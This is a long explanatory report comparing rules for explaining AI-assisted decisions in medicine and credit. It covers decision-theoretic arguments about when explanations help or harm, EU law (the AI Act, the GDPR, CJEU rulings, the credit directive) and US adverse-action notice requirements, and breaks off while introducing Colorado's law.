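# Explaining every AI output or only some: transparency rules for AI-assisted decisions

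## What an explanation rule decides

Doctors, lenders and officials use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about other people, such as which treatment to choose or whether to approve a loan or benefit. Many of these systems use models too complex for anyone to follow step by step, so lawmakers have demanded explanations. An explanation is a statement of reasons for one AI output. A universal mandate requires an explanation for every output of a given kind. A contingent rule requires or allows one only when a stated condition holds, such as a high confidence score or a refused loan.

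### One output under five rules

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a case that is convenient for comparing explanation rules. A doctor has to choose one of five lipid-lowering drugs for a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack some years ago. He takes his medicines and has no chest pain, but his triglycerides are very high and his LDL cholesterol is above target. An AI system recommends atorvastatin at 70% and fenofibrate at 30%, with a paragraph explaining that the patient's history puts him at very high risk, that statins come first for such patients, and that fenofibrate can be added later if his triglycerides stay high.

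Under a universal mandate, which is how Khanna and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act, the doctor sees the explanatory paragraph whatever the percentages are. Under a confidence-based rule, the doctor sees it only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, this doctor sees the two drug names and their percentages but no explanation, while a colleague who receives a recommendation with 90% confidence sees the explanation too.

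Under a competence-based rule, whether an explanation appears depends on the doctor rather than the output. The hospital tests its prescribers and shows explanations only to those who score on one side of a pass mark, so two doctors can see different screens for the same patient. Under an on-request rule, the explanation appears when the doctor presses a button.

An outcome-triggered rule doesn't require an explanation at this point, because nobody has refused the patient anything yet. If the doctor later adds fenofibrate and the patient's insurer, using its own software, refuses to pay, the rule requires that the patient receive an explanation.

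These rules also differ in the share explained, the fraction of all cases in which a rule leads to an explanation. The share is 100% under a universal mandate. Under the other rules, it depends on how the model's scores are spread, how skilled the staff are, how often the insurer refuses, or how often people press the button. A lawmaker may not know any of this in advance.

### The four choices

Every such rule settles who receives the explanation, what it contains, what triggers it and who controls the trigger.

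The recipient of an explanation may be the professional using the system, the person the decision is about, or a regulator. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so she can intervene. Engineers studying a crash afterwards need a detailed record of the car's decision process. Neither explanation would be useful to the other recipient. A targeted explanation is one chosen for a particular recipient or question, rather than a general account of the model.

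AI systems often show three things on the same screen: a recommendation of what to do (prescribe atorvastatin), a confidence score for how likely the recommendation is to be right (70%), and an explanation of why the system recommends it. A system can show any of these without the others, and evidence about hiding one does not necessarily apply to hiding another. For example, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists "providing recommendations only upon request" among the existing remedies for excessive dependence on AI. That remedy withholds the advice itself, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the advice stays on the screen and only the reasons are hidden.

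A confidence score is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence turn out to be right. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, so no single case can confirm or refute it. It also can't be assumed. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites research on medical imaging in which modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to predictions that are wrong fairly often.

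Beaudouin and colleagues cite a test from earlier work, under which a useful explanation of one decision should identify the main factors, show whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, or show why two similar cases came out differently. The second kind is called a counterfactual explanation. A loan applicant who learns what a higher income would have done has something to act on. Learning what would have happened had she been a man may expose discrimination, though it gives her nothing to act on.

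Explaining a single output is different from documenting a whole system, which means describing what data went into the model, what it is for, how accurate it is and where it fails. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) examines, among other cases, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, which asks banks to document design choices, data sources and assumptions. A supervisor can use this documentation to challenge a model, but a customer could read all of it and still not know why the bank turned her down. The word "transparency" covers both explanation and documentation, and a good deal of confusion about what laws require comes from mistaking a duty to document a system for a duty to explain each result.

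The trigger for an explanation determines when it is given as well as how often. An explanation triggered by a confidence score can come before the doctor decides, so it can still change the decision, for better or worse. An explanation triggered by the outcome comes afterwards. For example, O'Shaughnessy notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Those reasons come too late to improve the original decision, but they may lead someone to reverse it, and a lender who expects to write them may decide differently in the first place.

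A trigger can also determine which explanation an output gets, rather than whether it gets one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive designs in which the system explains only its top prediction when confidence is high and also explains the alternatives when confidence is low.

The last choice, who controls the trigger, deserves more attention than it gets. Under a confidence-based rule, an explanation appears when the model's confidence score passes a threshold, and whoever tunes the model influences that score. An overconfident model will show its reasons more often than its accuracy justifies. Under a competence-based rule, the employer controls the trigger by choosing the test. When explanations are given on request, the recipient controls the trigger. This saves time for people who have no use for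 the reasons, but it relies on people noticing when they need them, and a doctor who is wrong but certain will not ask. A rule triggered by refusal is harder to manipulate than any of these, because the person refused knows that it happened.

### Why more information should not hurt, and when it does

The simplest argument for requiring an explanation for every AI output is that a person can ignore an explanation she finds useless, so she should be no worse off for having it. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) formalized this kind of comparison mathematically.

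*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result as an equivalence. Suppose anyone holding one source of information about an unknown fact could produce a second source from it by adding random noise or discarding parts, without learning anything more about the fact. Then every Bayesian decision-maker, meaning one who revises her beliefs by the laws of probability and takes the best action given those beliefs, does at least as well on average with the first source, whatever her starting beliefs and the stakes. The converse also holds: if all such decision-makers find the first source at least as good, the second must be a noisy version of it. The result only covers averages, because sound evidence can still point the wrong way in a single case.

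An output with its explanation is at least as informative as the output alone, since one can always delete the explanation. The value of disclosure here means how much seeing a piece of information is expected to reduce a person's decision error. For the ideal reasoner, this value is never negative.

The value of an explanation may also be exactly zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as computed from the model's inputs and its prediction. An ideal doctor who already has the patient's data and the prediction, and knows how they relate to the disease, could work out anything in the explanation that bears on the diagnosis, so she gains nothing from reading it. Explanations can therefore help doctors only because doctors are not ideal reasoners. They overlook a shadow on a scan or forget a guideline, and the explanation reminds them.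 But Blackwell's guarantee that extra information cannot hurt also applies only to ideal reasoners, and Guo and colleagues note that an explanation's value to real people can be negative. Their zero result does not settle whether an explanation would help a refused loan applicant, who usually has neither the lender's model nor all of its inputs, and who wants to know why she was refused, not whether she will repay.

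The guarantee fails most plainly when people misjudge how reliable a piece of information is. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a small example, recast here as a treatment decision. A patient has a disease with probability 1/2. Treatment is worth 20 if the disease is present and −30 if it is absent, and doing nothing is worth 0. Treating breaks even when the probability of disease is 3/5, so with no further information the doctor does nothing. Suppose she then receives an accurate report. A low result rules the disease out, and a high result should raise its probability to 9/16. That is still below 3/5, so an ideal doctor does nothing. A doctor who reads too much into the high result raises the probability to 5/8 instead, and treats. The expected value of treating is then 20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16, or about −1.9. High results occur eight times in nine, so the report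 lowers her expected value by about 1.7 per patient compared with no report.

Persuasive reasons can lead people to give AI advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is usually called over-reliance. Khanna and colleagues find that explanations can mislead when the AI is wrong. Over-reliance describes how people act, so a doctor who distrusts a system can still over-rely on it because she is in a hurry.

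Researchers often measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice, which is close to the definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). That count can mislead. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 60% of the time, and nothing on the screen shows which of the AI's answers are wrong. The doctor should always follow the AI, but every mistake she then makes will count as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at cases where the person and the AI disagree and testing whether the person follows the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would. It separately measures the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. An explanation could increase either overreliance or this loss.

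Underreaction does less damage. In Whitmeyer's analysis, a person who moves only partway from her starting belief to the correct one is never worse off with some information than with none. She can still do worse with a detailed report than a coarser one, because the detail splits one clear signal into a strong one and a weak one, and she doesn't act on the weak one.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives the general condition. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the person picks the best action for every belief the evidence could justify. Someone who follows a fixed rule, such as a habit, a hospital protocol or a legal test, does not do that. The expected loss from her rule can be plotted as a curve against the belief that the evidence actually supports. More information pushes those beliefs outward, towards certainty. It never hurts, whatever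 form it takes, exactly when the curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never rises above it. The overreacting doctor breaks this condition because her loss jumps up at the belief where she starts treating too soon.

Limited attention is a separate problem, even for people who reason well about what they take in. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models an adviser, such as a teacher or doctor, who cares only about the quality of the recipient's decision. The recipient also cares about how much effort it takes to process information, so she may ignore some of it. When the question has two possible answers, the adviser should disclose everything. When it has three or more, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information so that the recipient focuses on the distinctions that matter most.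 By this reasoning, a long explanation is less risky when the question is whether a patient has a tumour than when it is which of five drugs to choose.

### What counts as welfare

Economists compare explanation rules by how much welfare they produce, and the result depends on what they count as welfare. Decision accuracy is the easiest part to measure. The net effect of an explanation is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right minus the loss when it is wrong, each weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and explanations raise doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points in those cases and lower it by 10 points in the rest. The net effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. For a contingent rule, the gain per explained case must also be multiplied by the share of cases explained. A rule that gains 3 points per explained case but explains only half of them adds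 1.5 points overall, less than the 2 points gained under a universal mandate.

Accuracy does not account for the reader's time, which a busy clinic may value highly, or for what firms pay. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost, including the cost of creating and storing decision logs, and hold that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs. O'Shaughnessy adds that explanations can reduce a model's performance, reveal proprietary details or put privacy at risk.

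An explanation rule can also affect people's ability to contest a decision, which has no obvious price and which accuracy figures don't measure. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports what a panel of health professionals, software developers, patients and others wanted from medical AI. The right to ask for human review of an automated decision ranked first, with 84% calling it essential. An explanation of the determining factors, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence followed at 68% each, although an explanation presumably makes an appeal easier to argue. Support for a right to human contact weakened in the highest-stakes scenarios, where participants doubted that anyone could deliver it.

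A rule that makes decisions more accurate can also make them harder to contest. If a model's scores are calibrated, its low-confidence outputs are the ones most often wrong. A confidence-based rule hides the reasons for those outputs, which may well protect the doctor from a persuasive mistake, but a patient who later wants to challenge the treatment needs those reasons. A rule could serve both of them by keeping the explanation off the doctor's screen, storing it, and releasing it to the patient on request. This would require producing and keeping an explanation for every case.

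## European Union law: explanations for some decisions, not all

Two European Union (EU) laws bear most directly on AI-assisted decisions about people. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates the use of personal data, whatever the technology. A newer directive on consumer credit adds a right for people who apply for loans. None of these laws requires an explanation for every output of a high-risk AI system. People often claim that EU law does, and Khanna and colleagues' label for universal explanation, the "EU AI Act mandate", reflects that view.

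A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring borrowers, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, including the law on medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

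| Provision | Recipient | Content | Trigger | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | A system whose outputs the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Supply of any high-risk system | Some instructions only "where applicable" |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Person the decision concerns | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, without reasons | An Annex III system makes or assists a decision about a person | Separate rules for law enforcement |
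| AI Act, Article 86 | Person the decision affects | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A request, after a significant decision that the person considers harmful | Critical infrastructure; limits in other laws; cases where EU law already gives the right |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person whose data the firm uses | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | A request, where a significant decision is solely automated | Case-by-case limits for trade secrets and other people's data |
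| GDPR, Article 22 | Same person | Human review and a chance to respond and contest | A significant, solely automated decision | The ban on such decisions lifts for contracts, consent or an authorising law |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer | An explanation of the credit assessment | A request, where the assessment involves automated use of personal data | Credit outside the directive, such as mortgages |

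### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 comes closest to a universal mandate because it covers every high-risk system. Providers must design their systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions on matters such as accuracy and known risks. But this duty concerns the system and is owed by one business to another. For that reason, Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, sets Article 13 aside when asking what a consumer can demand. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a system without that ability can comply if deployers can interpret its outputs in some other way.

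For the doctor choosing a lipid-lowering drug, a provider could plausibly satisfy Article 13 with the two drug names, their percentages and a manual stating how often recommendations at 70% confidence turn out to be right. The Article doesn't obviously rule out a screen that hides the explanatory paragraph when confidence is below 80%. No court has tested this, since Article 13 doesn't apply yet. Article 14, on human oversight, gives a reason for caution about explanations. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and a persuasive paragraph supporting wrong advice would make that harder.

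Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III high-risk systems to tell people when such a system is making or assisting a decision about them. The notice doesn't include reasons for the decision, but it is useful because people who don't know an AI system was involved are unlikely to ask what it did.

Only Article 86 of the AI Act gives an individual a right to reasons. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, but she need not prove the harm before asking. The right still applies when a human makes the final decision. For example, a loan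 officer who reads a score and then refuses the loan has still decided on the basis of the output.

The deployer has to explain the decision, though, not each output behind it. If a benefits office runs an applicant's file through a model five times and then turns her down, she can ask what part the model played and what the main reasons for the refusal were. Article 86 doesn't clearly entitle her to reasons for all five results. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation without creating duties, support this reading by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

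Article 86 is restricted to Annex III, so it normally gives a patient no right to an explanation of a prescription that software recommended to the doctor. Such software is normally a medical device, which makes it high-risk through Annex I. If a public body later uses AI to decide whether the patient is eligible for a healthcare service, that use is on the Annex III list and he can ask for reasons. It is less clear whether he can do so when a private insurer refuses to pay for fenofibrate, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention claims.

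### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. For contracts and consent, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

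Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, and scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues* that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right into national law. Those who wanted a right across the EU looked to Article 15(1)(h), which lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. This right also applies to favourable decisions, so someone whose loan a computer approved can ask too.

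Both Articles apply only to solely automated decisions, which could leave a loophole when one company computes a score and another takes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21). A German lender had refused a loan to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would lack the necessary information, which the agency holds.

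Under this test, the more closely people follow a score, the stronger the legal case for treating the score itself as the decision. The Court was dealing with an outside agency, so it remains open whether the same reasoning applies to a doctor or official who routinely accepts the advice of in-house software. The test is also hard for an applicant to use, because she doesn't know how heavily the lender relied on the score.

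### What counts as an adequate explanation

SCHUFA established when the GDPR's rights apply but, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, left open how much a company has to reveal. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but decided that the agency had already told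 her enough, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the data it had used on CK, its mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also list scores calculated by the same method over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account herself.

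The CJEU requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the particular result. That person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must provide an explanation even if its model is complex. A formula alone isn't enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because a layperson couldn't follow either. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for example, that two more years at the same address would have changed the result. The Court also required the agency to explain the difference between the good score it had sent her and the bad one that led to the refusal.

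The standard follows from the purpose the CJEU gave the right, which is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it. An explanation they can't understand doesn't help them do either. On this reasoning, the Court described Article 15(1)(h) as containing "a genuine right to an explanation". For solely automated decisions, this settles most of the old scholarly dispute.

The judgment casts doubt on some earlier national rulings. Górski describes decisions in Amsterdam and Austria under which a company had to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor matters across all applicants. Such weights can mislead an individual. Income may account for half of a model's behaviour overall, while one applicant was refused because of her credit history. A company that reports only aggregate weights now risks failing to explain the decision it made.

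The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that it is true. The CJEU described what the company must explain and gave her a separate right to check that the data about her are correct, but it didn't give her the means to test the explanation against the model. A company could pick the most flattering of several true counterfactuals, or get the explanation wrong, and she would probably need a regulator or a court to find out.

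A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must hand the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person sees. A member state can't fix the outcome in advance, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. Under this procedure, companies don't have to publish their models, but they can't refuse an explanation just by claiming secrecy. The process is slow, however. CK's case concerned a contract worth €120 a year, and more than five years passed between the first ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment.

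It is doubtful whether standard technical methods can meet the test. State and colleagues showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision, including charts that assign each factor a share of the result. They collected nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The sample is tiny and the study doesn't apply the CJEU's test, but the experts judged compliance much as the Court did, by whether a person could use the explanation to exercise her rights.

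### A separate right for borrowers

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) sets a lower threshold for explanations than the GDPR. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision. Górski stresses the word "involves". A borrower need not show that a computer made the decision alone, or that the lender drew strongly on a score. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

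National laws implementing the directive must apply from 20 November 2026, so the right is new and its content unsettled. Górski argues that lenders should read "explanation" broadly, as a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual terms and connects them by argument, as a judge does when giving reasons. He observes that we don't expect a judge to report which neurons fired, yet many technical methods offer something similar. The comparison is a good one, but a justification composed after the fact can be reasonable and still not describe why the model scored the applicant as it did, and the CJEU's words "actually applied" seem to require at least some fidelity to the model.

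Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring. That conclusion is probably too broad, because the directive doesn't cover mortgages, for instance, or loans to a sole trader for her business. If a bank officer uses a score to help decide on such a loan, the GDPR may not apply either, and Article 86 could then apply.

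### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act was supposed to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for their design and list the duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 therefore applies to credit-scoring systems from 2027 and to medical devices from 2028. Article 26(11), which concerns only Annex III systems, applies from 2027.

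The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. That article is in Chapter IX, and the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for provisions without their own date. On that wording, the right already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the "rules for high-risk AI systems in Annex III" under December 2027 but doesn't mention Article 86, so it doesn't settle whether that date covers the right.

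The right may have almost no effect for now because of a transitional rule in Article 111(2). As amended, the rule applies "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, to operators of older high-risk systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after the Chapter III date. Read literally, this means a bank whose scoring system came onto the market in 2025 does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until the system is substantially redesigned after 2 December 2027. On this reading, nobody could yet rely on the right, because every system in use today is older than that date. According to a recital, new units of an unchanged model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

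A court might well read the exemption more narrowly. According to the recital, its purpose is to give providers time and spare them new certification, and a bank can tell a customer why it turned her down without either. But Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. Someone who wants reasons in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if she can use the GDPR or the credit directive instead.

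The GDPR may change too. The AI Omnibus does not amend it, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the Omnibus as one part of a larger package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part would rewrite the opening of Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let firms rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. This would make automated decisions easier to justify without removing the right to contest them. Parliament was still working on the data-protection proposal in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* report.

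### Whether written guidance helps

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay partly on the grounds that technical standards and guidance were late. Guidance will help only if developers can turn it into explanations that people understand. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this in two experiments with 194 graduate students, most of whom had some experience in data science or software engineering.

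The students received a working model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using a photograph. They spent about eight hours writing a general account of the device and an explanation of one diagnosis. In the first experiment, 124 students worked under six versions of a policy. Some versions contained a single sentence calling for clear, timely and accessible explanations, and others added a detailed list of requirements. The versions also differed in their stated purpose, which was either collaboration between people and AI or the dignity of individuals, and some stated no purpose. Students assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed version, and compliance counted towards their grade.

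The wording made little difference. Students tended to include what they found natural, such as accuracy figures, whether or not their version asked for it. Grading had more effect, raising compliance with almost every requirement. Still, only 20% of the graded group reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. No explanation in either experiment complied fully with the policy.

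Complying with the rules also did little to make the explanations understandable. The researchers judged that 88% of the single-diagnosis explanations in the first experiment, and 86% in the second, required expertise in machine learning. Only four met the required eighth-grade reading level. Nearly all the students in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying what the highlighting meant, and one printed the numerical importance of the pixels in the top row of the photograph. A few explanations were much better, including one that named the patient's condition, explained that it could lead to blindness and told the patient to see a specialist urgently.

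These results don't rule out effective regulation. The students had no designers, clinicians or compliance staff, and researchers rather than patients judged what patients would understand. The two experiments also differed in more than grading, because the second told students whom they were writing for. Still, Nahar and colleagues identify a specific risk for a rule like Article 86. An inspector who checks that an explanation names the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision may find that compliance rises while patients and borrowers understand no more than before.

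### Universal preparation, contingent delivery

The universal duties in EU law concern the design of systems and notice to the people affected. Once Article 13 of the AI Act applies, every high-risk system must produce outputs that its deployer can interpret. Article 26(11) will require deployers to notify everyone whose case an Annex III system helps to decide. The GDPR also requires firms to give people general information about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, before any decision is made.

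The right to reasons for a particular decision always depends on a request, and usually also on how automated the decision was, how serious its effects are or what kind of system produced it. Article 86 is close to an outcome-triggered rule, except that the person affected decides whether the outcome was bad. Under the GDPR and the credit directive, the outcome doesn't matter. The share of decisions explained could be very small under all three laws, since it depends on how many people know about the right and use it.

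A lender can't tell in advance which applicants will ask for an explanation, so it has to keep enough information to explain any decision the rules cover. The cost of complying therefore won't fall in proportion to the number of requests. EU law leaves open what professionals see before they decide. As long as doctors can interpret an AI system's output, a hospital seems free to show them an explanation every time, only when the system's confidence is high, or only when they press a button.

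## United States credit law: reasons after a refusal

United States credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, whereas in EU law a person who wants reasons usually has to ask for them. The US duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976. The Act also bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, apply however a lender makes its decisions, so they already covered AI models when lenders began to use them.

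### What sets off a notice

Under Regulation B, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms of one account without doing the same to others like it, or refuses to raise a credit limit. A refusal can occur without a formal application. If a lender looks into a person's record and tells her it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, treats that as a refusal.

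The lender must normally send a notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice can give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the second option, the refusal triggers only a notice of the right to ask, and the applicant gets the reasons only if she requests them.

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. The lender can't just tell an applicant that she fell short of a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, which O'Shaughnessy quotes, the reasons must describe "the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

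A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers where the lender got its information. If a refusal rests even partly on a report from a credit bureau, the lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four. An applicant can receive two different lists, because these factors explain the score while the ECOA reasons explain the decision.

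Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA has separate notice requirements for information from third parties other than consumer reporting agencies and for information from the lender's corporate affiliates. When a landlord or employer supplied the information directly, the lender need only tell the applicant that she may ask what it was. A refused borrower's rights over her rent history therefore depend on how the lender obtained it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out.

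A lender tells an approved applicant about the approval, but the ECOA gives her no right to reasons. She also has no right to reasons if she asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000. If a lender uses a credit report to set terms materially worse than those many other customers get, the FCRA normally entitles her to a "risk-based pricing" notice. If the lender used a credit score, the notice includes her score and the key factors behind it. Lenders can avoid working out who received worse terms by sending a credit score disclosure to every applicant instead.

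### From a score to stated reasons

Suppose a woman applies for a $10,000 car loan. The lender's model adds up points for four factors, and the lender refuses her because her total is 68 and the minimum is 100.

The CFPB's official commentary accepts two ways of picking out the principal reasons. The lender can find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. With invented but plausible numbers, the results look like this:

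| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 28 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Balances compared with credit limits | 22 | 30 | 8 | 36 | 14 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 20 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 12 |
| Total | 68 | 114 | 46 | 102 | 34 |

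A lender gives a refused applicant two reasons. If it compares her with all applicants, the reasons are a short credit history and too little time in her job. If it compares her with applicants who only just passed, the reasons are high balances and too many recent inquiries. Neither notice is false, but they have no reason in common, even though the model, the data and the decision are the same. Most people who only just pass also have short histories, so hers does little to set her apart from them.

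The lender's choice of method affects what she does next. If the notice mentions her history and her job, she can do little but wait. If it mentions balances and inquiries, she may pay off a card and stop applying for credit for a while. But even if her balances and inquiries matched those of applicants who just passed, she would score only 94 points, and the lender would refuse her again. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this. To learn it, she would need a counterfactual explanation of the kind the CJEU has suggested for automated decisions.

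The lender can choose whichever method gives reasons that look better in a letter. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method, which is a weak constraint when the approved methods can disagree this much.

A complex machine-learning model has no table of points from which a lender can read the reasons for a refusal. Lenders can use software that estimates how much each input moved the score relative to a baseline, but choosing the baseline raises the same problem as choosing the comparison group. O'Shaughnessy cites research on data scientists whose explanation methods gave conflicting answers. The data scientists had no reliable way to choose between the methods and tended to favour those that matched their intuitions.

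### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which state how it reads existing law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concerned lenders whose algorithms are so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB said they must give those reasons anyway. According to O'Shaughnessy, a footnote warned that explanations based on "approximate models", which are simpler models that imitate the one the lender uses, might not be accurate enough.

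The following year, a CFPB circular (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample notice when none of the listed reasons was the real one. The checklist has common reasons such as bankruptcy or the number of recent inquiries. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

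The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and neither is in force in December 2026. The withdrawal had limited effect because the ECOA and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone is still breaking the law. Under the instructions for the sample notices, which predate the circulars, ticking the closest box doesn't satisfy the rule if that reason wasn't a factor the lender used.

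The withdrawal removed the parts of the guidance that mattered most for AI, which were the warning about approximate models and the examples of how much detail is enough. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. A cautious lender would probably still follow the circulars, though it has less reason to fear the CFPB if it doesn't.

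### Colorado and California

Colorado uses a similar trigger in a law that covers much more than credit. Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before that Act applied. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, even if a human makes the final decision.

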